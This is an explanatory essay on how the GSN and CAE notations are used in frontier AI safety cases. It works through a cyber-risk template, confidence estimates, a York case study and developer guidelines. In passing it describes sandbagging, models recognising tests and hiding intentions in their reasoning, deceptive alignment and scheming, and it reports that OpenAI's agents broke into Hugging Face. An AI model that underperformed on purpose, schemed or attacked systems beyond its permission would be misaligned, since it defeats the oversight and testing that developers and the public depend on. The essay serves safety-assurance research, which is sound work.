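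The abundance of GSN examples seems to affect which notation these tools use, mainly by influencing researchers' choices. Yu and colleagues picked GSN because it is popular. Testing a generator also requires human-written cases for comparison, and Ikhwantri and Marijan's collection has seven in GSN and none labelled as CAE. The 217 generated cases are now public, which gives future researchers another reason to choose GSN.

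None of these studies left the notation open, so they don't show whether models would use GSN more often than CAE by default. Researchers could test this by asking a model for a safety case without naming a notation, then asking for the same case in GSN and in CAE and comparing the mistakes. Some automated work does use CAE, since the checker by Murugesan and colleagues works on Assurance 2.0 diagrams.

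A company that writes its cases in CAE should test a reviewing tool on its own cases before relying on it. A tool that works well on GSN may have been developed without any examples of side-claims, so it could classify one as an ordinary sub-claim or fail to flag that one is missing.

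## What authors of frontier AI safety cases choose

People who write safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models, have little established practice to follow. Most published examples are sketches and templates rather than finished cases for real systems. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) concluded that developers could already produce rudimentary cases, but that cases for future systems would probably need research breakthroughs. Writers therefore need a notation that can show an argument before much of its evidence exists.

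### Why the first templates used CAE

Arthur Goemans and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK's AI Safety Institute wrote *Safety case template for frontier AI* to show how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. They described both notations and chose CAE because its visual syntax is "less complicated than GSN", which they thought would help readers who knew neither notation.

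They also had links to the CAE school that may have influenced them, although they don't give this as a reason. They took their types of step from Bloomfield and Netkachova, say that Bloomfield's 2021 templates for autonomous systems influenced their structure, and thank him for feedback.

The stated reason is weaker than it looks, because readers of the template have to learn about as many elements as readers of core GSN, which has six. They can start with the three elements of plain CAE, but the template adds side-claims, defeaters and "out-of-scope claims", for a total of six. The out-of-scope claims show where the template would fit into a full safety case, for example beside claims about biological weapons. Authors who want an accessible notation can also simplify GSN, as the Alan Turing Institute did for its assurance platform.

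*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, by Steve Barrett and colleagues, applied Assurance 2.0 to the Goemans template, partly because the template was available and cyber misuse was relatively well understood. The template already had typed steps and side-claims, so it needed little translation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), also used CAE, citing recent AI work that did the same, including the Goemans template. Precedent seems to have influenced both choices, so the three projects are not three independent judgements in favour of CAE.

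### From unacceptable risk to a test score

The Goemans template makes an "inability" argument, which is an argument that the model could not cause the harm in question even without safeguards. Its main claim is that deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The table follows one line of the argument down from that claim. "Uplift" means raising an attacker to the level of a more capable kind of attacker.

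| Claim | How the template supports it | Side-claim | Support for the side-claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploying the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk | Decomposition into conventional and novel attacks | These cover every relevant attack | None |
| The system gives no uplift in conventional attacks | Decomposition into risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target | The developer has chosen suitable risk models | Respected risk research or outside review |
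| It can't help a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure | Substitution of two sets of test tasks for real attacks | The tasks and thresholds are adequate | Experiments and expert judgement |
| It stays below the threshold on the tasks about finding weaknesses | Decomposition into ways of running the test | The developer has chosen suitable ways | Expert judgement |
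| It stays below the threshold in one kind of test | Substitution of a measured score for an ability | The test brought out the system's full ability | Records of the testers' work, outside reviews and results of further training |

The line of argument ends with a claim that somebody can check, for example that the system did not score above the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience. The tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a computer system. They are easy to mark because the solver either finds the string or doesn't.

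Suppose apprentices solve 30% of the tasks and the AI system solves 25%. The lowest claim is then true, but the claim about the system's ability is false if the testers gave it poor instructions and an attacker with better tools could get it to solve 35%. The last side-claim covers this danger and also "sandbagging", in which a system deliberately performs badly on a test.

A reader of the test report alone would see that 25% is less than 30%. The template shows five other statements that the reader must accept before concluding that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues intended this, since they say developers' safety tests already rely on such an argument without stating it.

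The second side-claim is one of the hardest to support. Under the template, developers should test at least the easiest attacks, on the assumption that a system unable to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. That assumption may not hold for a system that is useless to a beginner, who can't follow its suggestions, but saves an expert weeks of work. Some attack methods are also secret for national security reasons, so the developer may not know what to test.

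Capitalized terms in the claims are defined in a separate table. A "Technical Non-Expert", for example, has a budget of at most $1,000 and several weeks for the operation. This keeps the claims short, but someone who looks only at the diagram won't see the budget. A GSN author could have put a context node beside the claim, pointing to the definition.

### Side-claims without support

The template contains eight side-claims, including some above and beside this line, and leaves three of them as assumptions without evidence:

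- Conventional and novel attacks cover every relevant attack.
- The choice of tasks and the choice of thresholds are the only things that determine whether the tests are adequate.
- Inadequate testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons why a test might underestimate the system.

A GSN author could do this correctly by adding three assumptions to the diagram. In CAE with blocks, a side-claim eventually needs support, so the template is less strict than the method it borrows from.

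Goemans and colleagues say that the first of these side-claims needs no evidence because conventional and novel attacks are opposites, but their definitions don't quite make them opposites. A conventional attack uses techniques that are "well-understood and currently observed", while a novel attack uses speculative AI capabilities for methods that nobody yet knows. An attack that security agencies have seen but don't yet understand is neither. Defining a novel attack as any attack that isn't conventional would easily fix this, but someone has to notice the problem first, and having to support the side-claim would have given them a reason to compare the two definitions.

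The same side-claim covers whether the list of parts is complete, but not whether acceptable parts make an acceptable whole. Suppose a developer would accept a 1% chance of a serious attack each year, and estimates the chance at 0.7% for conventional attacks and 0.6% for novel ones. Each risk is acceptable alone, but together they come to about 1.3%. One level higher, where the template divides AI risk into cyber risk, weapons and loss of control, the side-claim does include this condition. The problem was evidently known when the template was written, but the notation doesn't require the condition to be stated at every step.

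### How confident a developer could be

Barrett and colleagues asked how sure a developer would have to be of each part of the cyber argument. They took a small fragment with seven components and found that 95% confidence in its main claim required about 99.3% confidence in every component, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

With 95% confidence in each component, confidence in the main claim would be only about 70%. They doubt that developers can reach 99.3% for judgements about uncertain future events, and expect the whole argument to be harder still. Their calculation assumes that the components are independent and must all hold. They note that several arguments for the same claim might give a better result. For example, if two independent arguments each had a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one was sound would be 99%. Two arguments that relied on the same flawed test would not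 be independent, though.

They estimated confidence in each component using a version of the Delphi method, which combines the judgements of a panel of experts, with language models as the experts. They say this makes the estimates reproducible and potentially more transparent. But reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The study found that credible numbers for confidence are difficult to produce, but that trying to produce them can improve a safety case.

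A developer can also become more confident by claiming less. "The chance of cyber misuse causing more than a stated amount of damage is at most 1%" may be easier to support than "The system poses no cyber risk", which is very hard to support, and either notation can express it. The control-system example does this with its limits for H2 and H3. Goemans and colleagues avoided a numerical limit because they thought it would suggest a precision that AI testing doesn't have. Their wording reflects the state of the evidence more accurately, but readers have to decide for themselves what "unacceptable" means.

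### Labels for AI arguments

Lee and colleagues classified the claims, arguments and evidence that an AI safety case may contain, to give AI developers reusable parts. They list five types of argument, which may overlap: demonstrative, comparative, causal, risk-based and normative. A reviewer can tell which condition to check from a CAE block, but not from a label such as "comparative".

Comparative arguments are still worth naming because AI developers often have no right answers to test against. The study's main example is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. Its developer might argue that it does no worse than the officials who did the job before. The argument should include a side-claim that the officials' performance was acceptable, since nobody may ever have checked it, and another that the officials and the system judged comparable bids.

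The study also describes reusable patterns, an idea it traces partly to Kelly's work at York. One pattern deals with the case where a company builds its product on another firm's language model and that model is updated without the company's knowledge. The safety argument may then be about a model the product no longer uses. GSN's contracts between modules suit this problem better than anything in basic CAE, because they require someone to compare the version in the supplier's argument with the version in use.

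### A GSN case from York

Researchers at York have continued to use GSN for AI. Their 2025 BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) uses it, and Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) used it for a case study on frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They say they chose GSN because high-risk industries use it widely, and they cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a GSN safety case. That figure comes from a case study in a national research assessment, for which universities describe the impact of their own work, not from an independent survey. All three authors work at York, which probably influenced their choice as much as the reason they give.

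Their top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument below it covers two hazardous events:

- The model has capabilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- The model is deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developers' aims but is pursuing others.

For each event, the argument goes through the controls during development, at deployment and after deployment, with evidence for each.

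GSN suits this aim because the three stages appear side by side under each hazard, so a reader can see at once if one has no evidence. But the structure comes from the authors' strategy, and a CAE author could use the same structure, since Adelard's kinds of decomposition include one by phases of a system's life.

The case study has the same weakness as G2 in the control-system example. Its argument covers only *identified* hazardous events, and the paper describes these as only two of many, so the top goal doesn't follow yet. This is acceptable in an illustration, but a real case would need a goal or an assumption stating that the list is complete.

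The evidence also needs more explanation than a GSN solution contains. The case study draws its evidence from published AI research, including a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers. Feakins and colleagues describe the study as reducing scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A solution can refer to this study in a few words, but the researchers tested particular models and situations, and the goal is about a different system in use. As with the formal verification of H1, CAE with blocks would require a side-claim that the result carries over to that system, and GSN would not.

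### Whether York's criticism is about notation

Feakins and colleagues criticize most existing work on frontier AI safety cases and say that none of the research they surveyed had been formally peer reviewed. They argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as aviation, and that this justification fails unless the researchers also adopt those industries' methods.

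Only one of their criticisms is directly about notation. In the Goemans template, the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks has evidence immediately below it, with no argument in between. The rules for CAE blocks forbid this, although plain CAE lets an author leave out the argument node. Redrawing the step in GSN wouldn't fix it, because GSN also connects evidence directly to a goal.

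The fault is in the content. The evidence consists of plans to monitor for new attacks, revise the safety case and take the system offline in an emergency. These plans could show that the developer would respond to a novel attack, but not that there is no risk of one. The template lists the objection that harm may happen faster than anyone can respond.

A better claim would be that the developer can stop a novel attack before it does unacceptable harm. If monitoring takes three days to detect an attack and the shutdown takes one more, the argument needs a side-claim that novel attacks take longer than four days to do unacceptable harm. A shutdown won't work at all if the developer has released the model for download. A required argument node might have led the authors to see this, so the York criticism supports the stricter versions of CAE more than it supports GSN.

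The main York criticism is about the substance of the argument, which in most AI safety cases is that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because they didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers to include earlier decisions in their safety cases too, such as which material on weapons to remove from the training data.

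AI developers could reply that they have to rely more on tests. They don't specify a model's abilities in advance, as engineers do for an aircraft, and often discover them only after training. If good tests show that a model can't help with an attack, its training history adds little. But the history matters when the tests are in doubt. For example, if a model might be hiding an ability, evidence that its training data contained nothing on the subject would help. Goemans and colleagues also deliberately limited their template to deployment, and they included monitoring and revision afterwards.

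The York authors also object to dividing the argument into separate safety cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the others. This objection can't apply to every division, since GSN's modules also divide arguments. A separate case for early training could still work if someone recorded which later claims depend on it and checked that the contexts match.

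### What developers publish

Companies that build frontier models have adopted the term "safety case" more readily than either notation. The AI Security Institute's *Safety cases at AISI* reported in 2024 that Anthropic's plans for more capable models included "affirmative cases" and Google DeepMind's included a "safety case with red team validation", meaning that people would try to find flaws in it. Neither phrase specifies a notation for the argument.

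In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company grouped its first guidelines into technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of incidents in which a model acted against its developers' intentions.

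According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines are mostly about what developers should do, such as keeping unalterable records of what AI agents do and tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested. The second recommendation bears on the Goemans template. In 2024 the template said that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging, but a model that recognises a test is in a better position to try it.

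Like the objectives in DO-178C, a list of good practices is not a safety case, because it lacks an argument that following them is enough. One guideline is that the software that grades a model shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to hide its intentions in that reasoning. In a safety case, this practice would support a claim that the reasoning remains a reliable guide to the model's behaviour, with a side-claim that nothing else in training teaches the model to disguise its reasoning. A developer could write this argument in CAE, GSN or prose.

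The September guidelines fill the gap that the York authors complain about by covering training, but they don't cover deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases as a new process. It also describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and from there to public release. This resembles the York case study's division by stages.

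OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others may still prevent harm. This is awkward to draw in either notation. Because a step needs all of its sub-claims, drawing a sub-claim for each layer implies that every layer has to work. The sub-claims should instead be that at least one layer will stop each kind of harm, and that the layers don't share a weakness. If three independent layers each fail 10% of the time, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. But if the same skill lets a model defeat all of them, they could fail together close to 10% of the time. OpenAI says its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that it shouldn't rely on isolating its models alone.

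That attack also makes inability arguments harder to use. A developer whose agents have broken into another company can't easily claim that its models lack dangerous hacking skills. It has to argue from safeguards or from its models' behaviour instead, and the Goemans template offers much less help with those arguments.

Some critics would prefer developers not to write safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that companies should publish risk reports instead. They reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development. Greenblatt's worry resembles Haddon-Cave's warning about starting from the conclusion that a system is safe. A report that starts with the question of how large the risk is may avoid this problem. A CAE or GSN diagram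 could do something similar with an estimate of the risk at the top.

### The UK institute's position

Staff at the UK AI Security Institute helped write the CAE template, but the institute has not adopted CAE as its preferred notation. In 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it said that CAE and GSN both provide a standard way to write incomplete arguments and arguments in which only the upper part is formally structured. It was unsure how much structure was appropriate for AI.

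The institute's later work left open which notation works best. *Safety Cases* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argued that safety cases could help developers show decision-makers that a system is safe, and set out open questions about how to write them. The accompanying blog post, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues), listed "which safety cases notation schemes work best for frontier AI" among the things nobody yet knows. Buhl and colleagues hope to make progress by writing more sketches and templates. The institute doesn't appear to have published an answer since. In 2026, Feakins and colleagues still described the choice of notation as an open problem before using GSN.

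More sketches will show what each notation can express, but not which one helps reviewers find mistakes. The institute said in 2024 that most of the crucial details will depend on scientific debate about experiments and their results, whatever structure an author uses.
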